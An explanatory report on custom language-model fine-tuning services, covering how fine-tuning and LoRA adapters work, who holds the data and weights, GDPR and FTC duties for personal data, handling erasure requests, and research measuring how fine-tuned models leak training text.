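# Training custom text-generation models for customers: data governance and misuse

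## What does a custom text-generation service do, and who holds the data and the model?

A custom text-generation service trains a language model on a customer's text so that the model writes the way the customer wants. A law firm might want drafts in its house style, or a clinic might want notes in its doctors' usual format. The company that runs the service, the provider, almost always starts from a base model, which is a general language model that a developer has already trained on a very large body of text. The provider then trains that model further on the customer's much smaller dataset. This further training is called fine-tuning, and it produces a custom model.

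OpenAI opened a self-serve version of the service for its GPT-3.5 model in August 2023. OpenAI reported that by April 2024 thousands of organisations had used it to train hundreds of thousands of models. Customers' text often describes or belongs to third parties, and the same training procedure can teach a model to write polite refund letters or scam emails. Who can notice these problems and step in depends a good deal on whose computers hold the dataset, the trained weights and the running model.

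### One job from start to finish

The customer first collects example prompts and pairs each with the answer the model should give. Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning* uses the example of a factual but sarcastic chatbot. When asked for the largest planet, the chatbot is meant to answer Jupiter and add a sarcastic remark doubting that the questioner has heard of it. Microsoft and OpenAI both require at least ten examples and advise starting with fifty carefully prepared ones. Microsoft warns that ten will hardly change the model's answers and that good results usually take hundreds or thousands. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* suggests drawing examples from historical, expert or logged data. In an ordinary company, that means old correspondence, support tickets and chat logs, which contain other people's words.

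Next the customer uploads the file, picks a base model and a training method, and starts the job. Microsoft's system automatically checks that the file has the right format and is smaller than 512 MB; some providers also screen the contents. Training takes minutes to hours. OpenAI saves a usable copy of the model, called a checkpoint, after each full pass through the data and keeps the last three. The older copies are useful because a model can improve at first and then start memorising its examples instead of learning from them. After training, the customer compares the custom model with the base model on examples that should have been kept out of the training data.

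Before releasing a custom model, OpenAI runs its own tests for harmful output and blocks the model if it fails too many of them. The model stays on OpenAI's servers, and the customer receives an identifier to include in requests to it. Microsoft charges an hourly fee to host a custom model, whether or not anyone uses it. It deletes a deployment that has been idle for more than 15 days but keeps the trained model, which the customer can deploy again. Other providers give the weights to the customer, who can then run the model on any suitable machine.

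### What the training rewards

Weights are the numbers inside a model that determine which text it produces. Training adjusts them so as to reduce a single quantity, the loss. In supervised fine-tuning, the kind that learns from example answers, the loss is

$$L = -\sum_{(x,y)} \sum_{t} \log P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here *x* is a prompt and *y* is the customer's answer to it. The answer consists of tokens, which are words or pieces of words; *y_t* is the token at position *t*, and *y_{<t}* is all the tokens before it. *P* is the probability the model gives to *y_t*. If the customer's letter ends with "regards", giving that token a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.11 to the loss, while giving it 0.01 adds about 4.6. The software adds up these amounts over the dataset and adjusts the weights, batch by batch, to reduce the total.

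The formula rewards only a high probability for the customer's exact wording. It has no term for whether an answer is true, whether the customer had any right to use it, or whether it will hurt somebody. The arithmetic is the same for legal memos and phishing emails. A model that would recite every answer word for word has the lowest possible loss, so memorisation is a risk even when the method is used carefully.

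Some services also sell reinforcement fine-tuning. The customer supplies prompts and a scoring rule, the model generates several answers to each prompt, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. Google Cloud says a typical dataset has a few dozen to a few hundred prompts. *LoRA Without Regret*, a set of experiments by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, estimates that when answers run to thousands of tokens, the model absorbs roughly a thousand times less information per token than in supervised training. That ought to leave less of the customer's text in the weights, although the estimate concerns learning capacity, not leaks.

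### Adapters

Full fine-tuning changes every weight, so each customer needs a separate copy of the whole model. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a cheaper way, low-rank adaptation, which has since become the leading one. A language model consists largely of matrices, big tables of weights. LoRA freezes each chosen matrix *W₀* and trains two thin matrices beside it, *B* and *A*, whose product has the same shape as the original:

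$$W = W_0 + BA$$

A 4096 by 4096 matrix holds 16.8 million weights. With a rank of 16, its adapter consists of two thin matrices, *B* (4096 by 16) and *A* (16 by 4096). Each holds 65,536 weights, for a total of 131,072, or 0.8% of the original. The provider or the customer chooses the rank, and a higher rank gives the adapter more weights to train. *B* starts as all zeros, so the custom model is identical to the base model at the first step, and everything that fine-tuning adds is stored in the adapter.

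For GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, Hu and colleagues cut the file needed for each custom model from 350 GB to 35 MB. A hundred custom models take up about 354 GB, including the shared base model, compared with 35 TB for a hundred full copies. A provider can permanently merge this smaller file, called an adapter, into the base weights, or keep it separate so that one server can handle requests from many customers, each with its own adapter.

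An adapter can match full fine-tuning if the dataset is not too large for it. Thinking Machines Lab trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models at ranks from 1 to 512 and found no difference on small and medium datasets, provided the adapter covered all the model's layers and not just the attention layers that Hu and colleagues had used. LoRA fell behind on datasets that exceeded the adapter's capacity. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, found that the two methods produce weight matrices with very different structure, so models with equal scores are not necessarily equivalent. Lorica (2026), in *What I learned from companies training their own models*, reports that Thomson Reuters began with simple LoRA tuning, which improved the target tasks but weakened other abilities, and then moved to heavier training of an open-weight model. An adapter is probably enough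 for a customer with a few thousand sample letters.

The adapter's most important feature for custody is that it is a small, separate file. Stanford RCpedia's *Fine-Tuning Open Source Models* (2025), a guide for researchers, gives its usual size as a few hundred megabytes, small enough to fit on a memory stick. The file is useless without the base model it was made for. If that model has open weights, which anyone may download and run, anyone who has the adapter can run the custom model. If the weights are closed, the adapter works only where the base model's developer has allowed the model to run.

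### Four kinds of service

When a customer tunes a closed model through the base-model developer's API (the interface through which one program calls another), that developer is also the provider and keeps both the base weights and the adapter. OpenAI works this way, as does Google with its Gemini models. A custom Gemini appears as an endpoint in the customer's cloud project but runs on Google's machines, and for recent models Google charges 1.5 times the base model's price for each use (Google Cloud, *About reinforcement learning fine-tuning for Gemini models*).

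Training platforms rent out the computing infrastructure for tuning open-weight models. On Tinker, the platform of Thinking Machines Lab, the customer writes the training program, chooses the data and the loss, and calls four functions that generate text, compute changes to the model's weights, apply those changes and save the result. Tinker runs the processors and stores the checkpoints. Thinking Machines Lab promises in *One Year of Tinker* (2026) that all content belongs to the customer and that the company never trains on it. Together AI's *Together Post-Training* describes a similar division of labour, with a choice between LoRA and full-weight training. The customer can have Together host the finished model or download the weights and run them anywhere.

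Cloud companies resell models from several developers. AWS's *Customize a model with reinforcement fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* lists Amazon's own Nova 2 Lite alongside OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20B and Alibaba's Qwen3 32B. The developer of an open-weight model may never learn that a customer has tuned it. AWS holds customers' data and states that the data never leaves its environment. Microsoft's standard training tier keeps data in one region, its cheaper global tier copies data and weights to wherever the training happens, and its cheapest tier doesn't guarantee a location.

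Contractors train a model as a project and deliver it to the customer. Fireworks AI also sells a training platform, but its Fireworks Lab sends engineers to work inside the customer's team. In *Own your intelligence*, Fireworks AI promises that the customer keeps the model, the data pipelines and the training recipes. Mistral, the French developer, does similar work under the name Forge. Its clients include hedge funds that keep their trading code on their own premises and out of the cloud, according to VentureBeat's *Mistral AI launches Forge to help companies build proprietary AI models*.

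| Service | Dataset | Adapter | Base weights | Who can watch the model in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model, tuned through its developer's API | Customer, with a copy on the developer's servers | Developer | Developer | Developer, on every request |
| Training platform for open weights | Customer; the provider's machines process it | Provider, and the customer after a download | Anyone | Provider while it hosts the model; after a download, only whoever runs it |
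| Cloud resale | Customer's account, on the cloud company's machines | Cloud company, in the customer's account | Cloud company and the developer; anyone, if open | Cloud company while it hosts the model |
| Contractor who delivers the weights | Customer, with access for the contractor's staff | Customer, on delivery | Customer has a copy | Customer, unless the contractor also hosts |

The last column describes technical ability, and a contract may forbid a provider to look at material it can access on its servers. If the contractor has trained all the weights, there may be no separate adapter, and the customer receives one complete model.

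### The market in late 2026

OpenAI is phasing out the service it opened in 2023. According to its published timetable, organisations that had never run a fine-tuning job lost access on 7 May 2026, and those that had not used a custom model in the previous 60 days lost it on 2 July. From 6 January 2027, the remaining customers cannot start new jobs either. Existing custom models keep running until OpenAI retires their base models. Many will stop on 14 January 2027, when GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o shut down, though some customers may be able to buy dedicated capacity for longer. As a replacement, OpenAI suggests GPT-6 Luna, a general model that has not been trained on the customer's examples.

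Google, by contrast, made supervised fine-tuning of Gemini 3.8 Flash generally available on 20 November 2026, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*. The same month's entries for the newer Gemini 4 models do not mention tuning, so customers can tune a capable model but not the latest one. Google also offers tuning for its open-weight Gemma 4 models, as Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models* shows.

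Amazon's model customization services are growing mostly through open-weight models. In February, Amazon extended reinforcement fine-tuning on Bedrock to gpt-oss and Qwen models (AWS, *Amazon Bedrock reinforcement fine-tuning adds support for open-weight models*, 2026). In March, it added twelve more open-weight models from OpenAI, Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba to SageMaker, where customers can tune them without managing any hardware (AWS, *Amazon SageMaker AI now supports serverless reinforcement fine-tuning for 12 additional models*, 2026).

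Microsoft's position is more awkward because so many of the models it offers come from OpenAI. In May 2026 it offered tuning of GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o4-mini and four open-weight models, with GPT-5 in private preview only. By June it had scheduled the GPT-4.1 family for retirement on 14 October. Microsoft has tried to soften this for customers who already depend on custom models. It announced on its blog that current customers could keep training GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, and that custom models could stay in use after the base model's retirement (davevoutila, 2026, *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*).

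Mistral sells the most labour-intensive version of this service. Forge, launched in March 2026, covers every stage of training, and customers can choose where the resulting model runs, according to Mistral AI's *Build AI models that know your enterprise*. Mistral AI's *Custom model training* reports more than 100 custom models in production. Scale AI, better known for preparing training data, tunes open models for businesses and government agencies. Scale AI's *Scale and NVIDIA Make Open Models Mission-Ready* (2026) mentions intelligence work for a customer in the US Department of War.

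The training platforms have expanded their range fastest. Tinker started in October 2025 with 14 models and a waiting list. It dropped the list that December and has since added more than 20 models, the largest with a trillion weights. Fireworks AI opened its own training interface to all customers in August 2026. Its published examples include Harvey and Heidi. Harvey tuned the open model Kimi K3 for legal work and raised the model's score on a legal benchmark from 10.8% to 19.7%. Heidi makes software that writes up doctors' consultations. These are vendors' success stories, but they show that customers are using training platforms for legal and medical work.

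Customers also need less skill than they used to. In November 2026 Thinking Machines Lab released Inkling 2 Small, a model that can run a fine-tuning job by itself. In the company's demonstration it wrote the tests, prepared the data, compared training plans and corrected its own mistakes. It finished tuning a small Qwen model in 4 hours and 17 minutes for $426, according to 智东西's *前OpenAI CTO推新模型，让用户自己训AI！创企估值被曝冲刺2600亿* (2026), a Chinese news report. Tuning lowered the model's prediction error on new data by about 15%. One demonstration by the seller is weak evidence of reliability, but almost any business could afford the price, including a dishonest one.

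### What this does to supervision

With a closed model, one company receives the dataset, runs the training, tests the result, handles every request and can switch the model off. It may do any of these things badly, but it has the opportunity. OpenAI's withdrawal removes one of the largest providers of that kind. It does not remove the demand, and much of what is now on sale to meet that demand involves open weights. (That is a judgement from what companies offer. It is not a count of where OpenAI's customers went.)

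A training platform has fewer natural chances to intervene. Its processors still handle the customer's tokens, so it could inspect them, but the customer's own program decides what to send and when. At Together AI, the scoring code also belongs to the customer. There isn't always a pause between training and use in which to test the finished model, since Thinking Machines Lab's *Tinker* lets customers generate text from a model that is still in training. Once a customer downloads the weights, the provider can no longer see what the model writes or turn it off. It can then rely only on what it learned about the customer beforehand and on any agreement the customer signed.

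Many customers pay for a model that nobody else can monitor. A hedge fund or a hospital has good reason to want this, but the arrangement that protects patients' notes from a provider's staff would protect a fraudster's mailing list just as well. Refusing to let customers download their models would not fully prevent misuse, because anyone with suitable hardware can tune an open-weight model without a provider. Since a platform reduces the money and expertise a customer needs, its checks are most effective against people who have little of either.

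A provider can still see customers who leave their models on its servers, and many will do so for convenience. Together AI promotes its service largely on offering training and hosting in one place. But the host may see only its direct customer, not the people using that customer's product. Google addressed this gap in November 2026 with an optional anonymised label that resellers can attach to each Gemini request. The label lets Google trace a violation to one end user instead of acting against the whole project.

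## Who is responsible for personal data in a customer's training set?

A file of old correspondence usually contains facts about people who have no contract with the provider and have never heard of it. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) determines who is responsible for these people's data. It covers any information about an identified or identifiable person, including a name in a support ticket. The United Kingdom kept a close copy of the law after leaving the EU. The United States has no general federal equivalent, and a provider's own promises matter more there.

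In an ordinary fine-tuning job, most duties fall on the customer. Providers write their contracts to keep it that way, but regulators look at what each company actually does with the data.

### Controller and processor

The controller decides why personal data is used and the essentials of how. It needs a legal ground for the use, and it must inform the people concerned and answer their requests. The processor handles the data on the controller's instructions and has narrower duties. It must keep the data secure, help the controller answer requests, and delete or return all of it when the work ends.

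The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), where national regulators agree on how to read the law, set out the test for telling controllers from processors in *Guidelines 07/2020 on the concepts of controller and processor in the GDPR* (2021). The controller decides the essential means of processing, which include which data to use, about whom, for how long and who may see it. A processor may make practical choices, such as the software or the detailed security measures, and remain a processor.

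On that test, the customer is usually the controller, because it picks the texts and decides what the model is for. The provider, which supplies the chips, storage and training code, is the processor. Thinking Machines Lab's *Service Terms of Use*, which govern its Tinker platform, assign the same roles. They also require the customer to guarantee that it collected all personal data lawfully, gave any notice and obtained any consent the law requires, and has a lawful basis for handing the data over. A contractor can become a controller if its engineers, rather than the customer, choose whose letters go into the dataset.

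A provider that trains its own base model on customers' emails has chosen its own purpose for the data, so under the GDPR it is a controller for that use and needs its own legal ground. Thinking Machines Lab promises in its terms not to train on customer content, but the attached data processing agreement lets the company anonymise personal data and use the result "for its own purposes". Anonymising is itself a use of personal data, and because the company decides why it happens, it is probably a controller for that step, whatever the contract calls it.

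The provider's role is harder to classify when it inspects customer content. Thinking Machines Lab reserves the right, without accepting a duty, to monitor this content by machine or by hand, and it lists OpenAI's moderation service among its subcontractors. A provider can argue that it does this as a processor, because the customer agreed to it in the terms and screening is part of running a secure service. But few customers would ask for screening, and the provider does it to enforce its own rules. Stopping a forbidden job seems defensible as a processor's work, but keeping the flagged texts to build a better detector does not.

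The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) took a similar position in its 2024 consultation on generative AI. It said that a company's role in each activity depends on its actual control over that activity, and that two companies can be joint controllers of the same activity. The developer of an open-weight base model normally has no role in processing the customer's data, since it never receives the customer's file.

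### A reply-writing model trained on old emails

Suppose a furniture retailer wants a model that drafts replies to customers, and has 40,000 customer emails with its staff's replies. Each email becomes a prompt, and the model learns to produce the reply. The training loss counts only the replies, so it doesn't directly reward the model for repeating what customers wrote. But the replies are full of names, addresses and order numbers, and the provider processes both the emails and the replies.

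The senders did not consent to any other use of their messages by writing to ask where their sofa was. Under the GDPR, consent has to be free, specific, informed and unambiguous, and people can withdraw it at any time. The retailer could ask everyone for consent, but few would answer, and each later withdrawal would raise the question of retraining. It also cannot easily rely on its contracts with buyers, because it can deliver a sofa without training a model.

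That leaves legitimate interest, a legal ground that requires a justification but not consent. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), adopted at the request of the Irish regulator, sets out a three-step test for AI models: the interest must be lawful, clearly stated and real; the use of personal data must be necessary for it; and the rights and interests of the people concerned must not outweigh it.

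The retailer passes the interest test fairly easily, since the EDPB lists a conversational agent that assists users as an interest that may qualify. The necessity test is harder, because the retailer may not use personal data if a model trained without it would do the job. The retailer should therefore ask whether the model could learn the same style from invented emails, or from real ones with the names and numbers removed. It would also struggle to explain why it needs all 40,000 emails, since good results usually take hundreds or thousands of examples, according to Microsoft's guidance.

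The balance of interests depends heavily on what senders could have expected. The EDPB tells regulators to look at the relationship between the person and the company, the setting in which the company collected the data, and what it told people. A buyer expects staff to read an email and perhaps to keep it in case of a dispute. Few would expect an outside company to train a model on it, especially if the email is six years old. A privacy notice helps, but publishing one does not by itself make the use expected.

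Purpose limitation is a separate obstacle, because the retailer collected the emails to deal with enquiries and training is a new use. Unless people consent, the test under the GDPR is whether the new purpose is compatible with the old one, given how closely the two are connected, how sensitive the data is and how the new use might affect the people in it. Drafting replies to the same sort of enquiry is fairly close to the original purpose. Writing sales emails would be further from it, and selling the model to other retailers further still. In its 2024 consultation, the ICO treated developing a general model and building an application on it as different purposes, so a broad statement about "improving AI" would not cover both.

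The retailer must inform customers before training begins. The notice must give the new purpose, the legal ground and the interest behind it, who receives the data, any transfer outside Europe, how long the data will be kept, and the right to object. An objection is far easier to honour before training than after. The emails also mention people who never wrote to the retailer, such as the neighbour who took in the parcel. The retailer must inform them too, unless contacting them is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. The EDPB reads that exception narrowly.

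Some emails will contain more sensitive information, such as health data when a customer explains that she uses a wheelchair and needs the delivery brought upstairs. Data about health, religion, sexual orientation and political opinions is among the GDPR's special categories, which a company may use only under a short list of exceptions, such as explicit consent. Legitimate interest is not on the list. The EDPB also cites a 2023 judgment in which the EU's Court of Justice held that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data in bulk and cannot separate them at the time of collection, one sensitive item can make processing the whole set unlawful. A retailer can search its stored emails before training, so it has less excuse for leaving sensitive items in.

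The provider's contract may be stricter still. Thinking Machines Lab forbids customers on its standard terms to upload any health or financial information, so a refund email with bank details would seem to break that rule. The agreement also describes the people in the data, apart from the service's own users, as individuals whose details "may be inadvertently included", which is a poor description of a dataset of customer emails.

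My reading of the example would be favourable only with conditions.

The retailer has a fair case if it trims the dataset, strips out identifying and sensitive details, tells people in advance and removes the data of anyone who objects. Uploading the whole mailbox based on an old privacy notice would be hard to defend.

### When the model itself counts as personal data

If the finished model contains personal data, the GDPR applies to storing, sharing and running the model as well as to the training file. The EDPB does not accept developers' argument that weights are only numbers as a general rule, because a model can absorb information about people in its weights and someone may be able to extract it.

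A model counts as anonymous only if, for every person in the training data, there is an insignificant likelihood that someone could extract that person's data directly from the model or obtain it through a query, deliberately or by accident. Regulators must consider every means that the controller or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to obtain the data. The next section covers measurements of how much data leaks in practice.

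Several details of the Opinion bear on custom models:

- A model open to the public may need tougher testing than one that only employees can reach.
- Filters on a model's answers may reduce leaks through queries, but they do nothing against someone who holds the weights. A customer who downloads an adapter therefore can't rely on the provider's filters.
- Passing a test against known attacks is evidence of resistance to those attacks only.
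- A model built to supply personal data from its training set cannot be anonymous. The EDPB's example is a model fine-tuned on recordings of one person to mimic their voice. A text model trained to write as a named executive looks uncomfortably similar.

The controller must prove that its measures worked. If its documents don't convince the regulator, the regulator may find that the controller breached its duty to demonstrate compliance. France's data protection authority advised in 2025 that whoever trains a model on personal data should record why the model is or isn't anonymous, normally with the results of attempts to extract data from it.

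The EDPB considers three situations in which a model was trained unlawfully on personal data. If the model still contains personal data and the controller that trained it also runs it, the regulator decides case by case how far the original breach affects the later use. If a different controller runs such a model, that controller should have checked appropriately whether the developer trained it unlawfully, considering the source of the data and any ruling by a court or regulator. If the model has become truly anonymous, the GDPR no longer applies to running it, and the earlier breach does not affect that use.

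Two of these could apply to the retailer at once. It is responsible for any personal data from its own emails that ends up in the adapter, and it should also have looked into the base model. A small firm can do little more than read the developer's published documents, though the EDPB accepts a less detailed check where the risks are lower.

Regulators can fine a company, temporarily limit its processing, and order it to erase the training dataset or even the model itself, according to the law-firm commentary *The EDPB Releases an Opinion on AI Model Development and Deployment*. The weakness of the third situation is that a company could train a model unlawfully, anonymise it and keep the benefit. But the company could still be fined for the training, and anonymity is hard enough to prove that few will find this an easy way to avoid the consequences.

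### The Digital Omnibus

The European Commission proposed changes to these rules in November 2025, in a package called the Digital Omnibus. The part that amends the GDPR is not yet law. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). The European Parliament has yet to agree its own, and talks between the institutions can't start until it does.

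A new article would state that companies may rely on legitimate interest when they process personal data to develop or operate an AI system or model. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, the balancing test would still apply because it is part of that legal ground, and people could object whichever legal ground a company used. The privacy group noyb, in *AI*, instead reads the text as a presumption that AI companies' interests come first. noyb is right that the safeguards named in the article add little, since the duties they refer to already apply. But its claim that AI processing would become automatically lawful goes further than the wording Cornelißen describes. For the retailer, the change would remove the argument about whether legitimate interest is available at all, but not the one about its customers' expectations.

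The Council would also relax the rule on special categories of data. Sensitive data could remain in a training set if it got there incidentally. A company that found such data would have to delete it or, if that were technically impossible, keep it out of the model's answers and away from third parties. This would help the retailer whose training set includes a stray email mentioning a wheelchair, but it would do little for a clinic that trains on patients' notes, because the clinic includes health data deliberately.

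The Commission had also wanted to narrow the definition of personal data. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the member states refused and instead wrote a rule on pseudonymised data, in which codes replace names. Such data would not count as personal for a recipient who cannot identify anyone from it. However, Cornelißen notes that processors would always stay under the GDPR. Replacing names with codes before an upload would still be sensible, but it would not release the provider from its duties.

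Parliament was expected to settle its position in February 2027, but that date looks doubtful. Its members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments, according to GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*. *Digital Omnibus*, from the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv, reports that negotiations in Parliament have paused over a split in the largest political group. Anyone training a model now should work from the existing law.

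### One erasure request, step by step

If a former customer asks the retailer to erase everything it holds about her, the retailer, as controller, must respond, normally within one month. It may keep her invoice for the tax authorities and perhaps an email it needs for a legal claim, but neither reason justifies keeping her data in a training set.

**The uploaded file.** The file is easy to deal with. The retailer deletes her emails from its own export, the cleaned version and the examples it held back for testing, then replaces or deletes the copy on the provider's servers. It should not rely on the provider to delete the data when the contract ends. Thinking Machines Lab agrees to delete or return personal data at the end of the service if the customer directs it to in writing. Otherwise, it tries to keep content available for 30 days after the contract ends, and then "may" delete it.

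A provider can rarely remove one person's data from a backup straight away. The ICO's general advice on erasure is to put such data "beyond use" until the normal cycle overwrites it. That means nobody uses it for anything else, and anyone who restores the backup deletes that person's data again. Thinking Machines Lab's terms exempt routine backups from the duty to destroy confidential information, but the separate clause on deleting personal data has no such exemption. A customer with many European clients should ask which clause applies to personal data in backups.

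The adapter contains no separate record of her to delete, because her emails and everyone else's each slightly changed nearly all of its weights, often millions of them. The reliable remedy is to delete the adapter, along with any saved checkpoints, merged copies and downloads, and train a new one without her data. For a small model, retraining may cost only a few hundred dollars, so it is hard to call it disproportionate. One retraining could also cover several requests received in the same month.

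Whether the retailer must do this depends on whether the model still holds her data. Under the ICO's guidance on AI, deleting someone from the training data does not require deleting the model, unless the model contains that data or someone could infer it from the model. The French authority's 2025 guidance favours retraining where proportionate and accepts output filters where it is not. Filters are a poor substitute once the adapter has left the provider's servers.

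**The base model.** If the provider kept the adapter separate, her emails never changed the base weights, so there is nothing to delete from them. Full fine-tuning produces a complete altered copy, which the retailer can have deleted without affecting the original. The base model would contain data from her emails only if the provider had used them to improve it, and no customer could then remove that data. The base model may contain information about her from another source, such as a public web page, but its developer is responsible for that, not the retailer.

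### What providers promise

Promises not to train on customer data are now common. They are worth having, because if a provider broke one, the customer's text would end up where the customer couldn't remove it. But they cover less than they seem to. Microsoft's statement that its Azure OpenAI service doesn't use customer data to retrain models, for example, doesn't cover who may look at the data or how long it is kept. Retention differs even between features of the same service. Microsoft automatically deletes images after the model has processed them, but keeps files in its Assistants feature until the customer deletes them. Customers have to delete custom models separately.

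Thinking Machines Lab promises more broadly not to use customer content to develop or improve its technology, or to share it with others for that purpose. The exception for anonymised personal data is in tension with this promise. The company also owns the technical data it collects about how customers use the service and may use it for any lawful purpose, although the definition of this usage data excludes customer content. AWS likewise promises not to train Bedrock's base models on customers' fine-tuning data.

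| Provider | Promise on training | Deletion | What to ask about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines Lab | No training on customer content | Personal data deleted or returned at the end, on written direction | Anonymised data and backups |
| Microsoft (Azure OpenAI) | No retraining on customer data | Varies by feature; custom models stay after an idle deployment ends | Retention of each file and model |

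Legal obligations override any promise to delete data. In May 2025 a US court hearing a copyright case brought by the *New York Times* ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including logs from many business users of its API. The requirement to keep new logs ended that September. The order covered model output, not training files, but an affected customer could not have kept a promise to delete its own clients' data within 30 days.

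Providers can also change what they have promised. Thinking Machines Lab may update its terms at any time and treats continued use as acceptance, though it promises to make reasonable efforts to announce material changes. A cautious customer keeps a dated copy of the terms that applied when it uploaded each file.

### The United States: broken promises and deleted models

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. In January 2024 its staff published *AI Companies: Uphold Your Privacy and Confidentiality Commitments*, a warning to companies that sell access to AI models ("model-as-a-service" companies). It said that a company that promises not to use customers' data for training and then does so may be breaking the law, whether it made the promise in its terms of service or in advertising. Leaving out an important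 fact could also count as deception. A second warning a month later dealt with companies that quietly change their terms to allow more use of data they already hold.

This protection differs from the GDPR's. The FTC asks whether the retailer or the provider misled anyone or treated them unfairly, but generally not whether the retailer had a legal ground for training on its emails. State privacy laws fill part of this gap, and Thinking Machines Lab lists eighteen of them in its data processing agreement.

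The remedy can include deleting models trained on the data. In 2021 the FTC settled with Everalbum, a photo storage company it accused of misleading users about face recognition and keeping photos after people had closed their accounts. Everalbum had to delete the photos and the models and algorithms it had developed with them. The FTC obtained similar terms from WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, in 2022 over children's data, and from the pharmacy chain Rite Aid in 2023 over face recognition. Its 2024 order against the security software company Avast covered products and algorithms derived from customers' browsing records.

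For a custom model, such an order could be fairly easy to obey, since the company might only have to delete an adapter. But a provider that had trained a shared base model on customers' files could lose the model its whole business depends on. Providers therefore have a good reason to keep customers' data out of shared weights.

It is unclear whether the FTC would still demand this. All these orders predate the agency's change of leadership in January 2025. They also came from settlements, so they show what companies accepted, not what a court would impose in a contested case. None involved a language model fine-tuned on a customer's text.

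## Can a custom model reveal the text it was trained on?

A custom model can reveal some of its training text. Most attacks recover only a fraction of it, and they work best when the attacker already knows part of the text. Fine-tuning text is more likely to leak than text from the base model's original training, because fine-tuning usually repeats a small dataset several times.

The furniture retailer that trained a model on 40,000 emails could face three kinds of leak. The first is verbatim reproduction, where the model might include one buyer's phone number in a reply to another. The second is membership inference, where someone works out that a particular email was in the dataset. This recovers no text, but if the dataset came from a debt adviser or a cancer clinic, the presence of someone's letter is itself private information. Third, fine-tuning can bring back personal details that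 the base model had memorised before the retailer used it.

A company that wants to show that its model is anonymous under data protection law should test separately whether someone can tell that a text was in the training data and whether the model reproduces details from it. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Noor, Lyu and Jiang, 2026) found that strong signs that a text was in the training data did not necessarily identify the details a model would later reproduce.

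### Recovering personal details

In *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models*, Furukawa and Oprea (2026) ran an experiment close to the retailer's situation. They took real medical and legal questions from Reddit, attributed them to invented people, and added exchanges in which the assistant uses those people's details, for example to draft an email to a doctor. They fine-tuned all the weights of Qwen2.5 7B, an open-weight model, and used the version saved after five passes through the data. Then they tried to recover each person's email address, city and date of birth.

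Given only a name from the medical dataset, the fine-tuned model produced the right email address within fifty guesses 15.9% of the time. The base model, which hadn't been trained on these people's data, did so 7.9% of the time, because an address often follows from a name. So fine-tuning accounts for about 8 percentage points. A list of fifty guesses is still useful to a scammer, who can write to every address. Given the rest of the person's conversation, the fine-tuned model produced the right city within fifty guesses 22.6% of the time, up from 8.0% before fine-tuning. Dates of birth hardly leaked.

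Attackers can extract training text even when a model's weights are secret. Furukawa and Oprea also tuned Google's closed Gemini 2.5 Flash through its API, and the success rate for extracting email addresses rose from 5.5% to 13.2%. Their method relied on the API returning the probabilities of the most likely next tokens, so it would be harder to use if the provider returned only text.

Fine-tuning directly trains a model to reproduce personal details that appear in the answers. In *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026) studied details that appear only in the prompts, using 26,306 real discharge summaries from a German hospital. They trained an adapter for Llama 3.2 1B to write follow-up plans, then had the model continue the text that came just before a name. It completed one name correctly before fine-tuning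 and one after. When they added the name's first letter, correct completions rose from 25 before fine-tuning to 91 after, but covered 15 distinct names both times. A retailer training a model on its staff's replies should probably clean those replies first.

### The simplest membership test

A text that was in the training data should have become more probable during fine-tuning. The simplest test measures that change by comparing the custom model with its base model:

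$$s(x) = \log P_{\text{custom}}(x) - \log P_{\text{base}}(x)$$

Here *x* is the text in question, and each log-probability is the sum over its tokens. If the custom model gives an email a log-probability of −120 and the base model gives it −180, the score is 60. A similar email from outside the dataset might get −170 from the custom model and −182 from the base model, a score of only 12, because the custom model has learned the retailer's style but not that email. Subtracting the base model's log-probability keeps a stock phrase such as "thank you for your order" from scoring high just because it is probable under any model. The tester then picks a threshold and treats every text that scores above it as training data.

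Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski (2026), in *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models*, tried this comparison on GPT-2, a small model from 2019. They fine-tuned all its weights on 10,000 news passages, going through the set three times, then mixed those passages with 10,000 the model had not seen. Given one passage of each kind, the simple score ranked the training passage higher 96% of the time. But when the threshold was set so that only 1% of unseen passages were wrongly flagged, it identified just 14.7% of the training passages. A refined score identified 82.6% at the same 1% rate. It uses only the tokens that the custom model fails to predict, where the effect of training is clearest.

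False alarms matter more outside the laboratory, where most candidate texts were never in the training data. If someone checks 10,000 emails and 100 of them were in the training data, a test with a 1% false-alarm rate would wrongly flag 99 of the other 9,900. The refined test would correctly flag about 83 of the 100, so nearly half of its positive results would be right. The simple test would correctly flag about 15.

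Both tests need token probabilities and a copy of the base model or something close to it. Anyone who downloads an adapter for an open-weight model can get both. The customer can too, and also has the held-back examples needed to set a threshold, so it can run the tests before releasing anything.

### Repeated records, extra passes and larger models

Noor and colleagues measured the effect of repetition. They planted 800 email addresses and phone numbers among 75,000 other training examples, some once and others up to fifty times. After training adapters for four small models, they gave each model the text that had come just before a planted value. Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 2 2B reproduced at least half of the values that had appeared ten times, but fewer than half of those that had appeared five times. Gemma 3 1B reached half only at fifty appearances. VaultGemma, a model whose original training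 had included differential privacy (explained below), did not reach half even at fifty.

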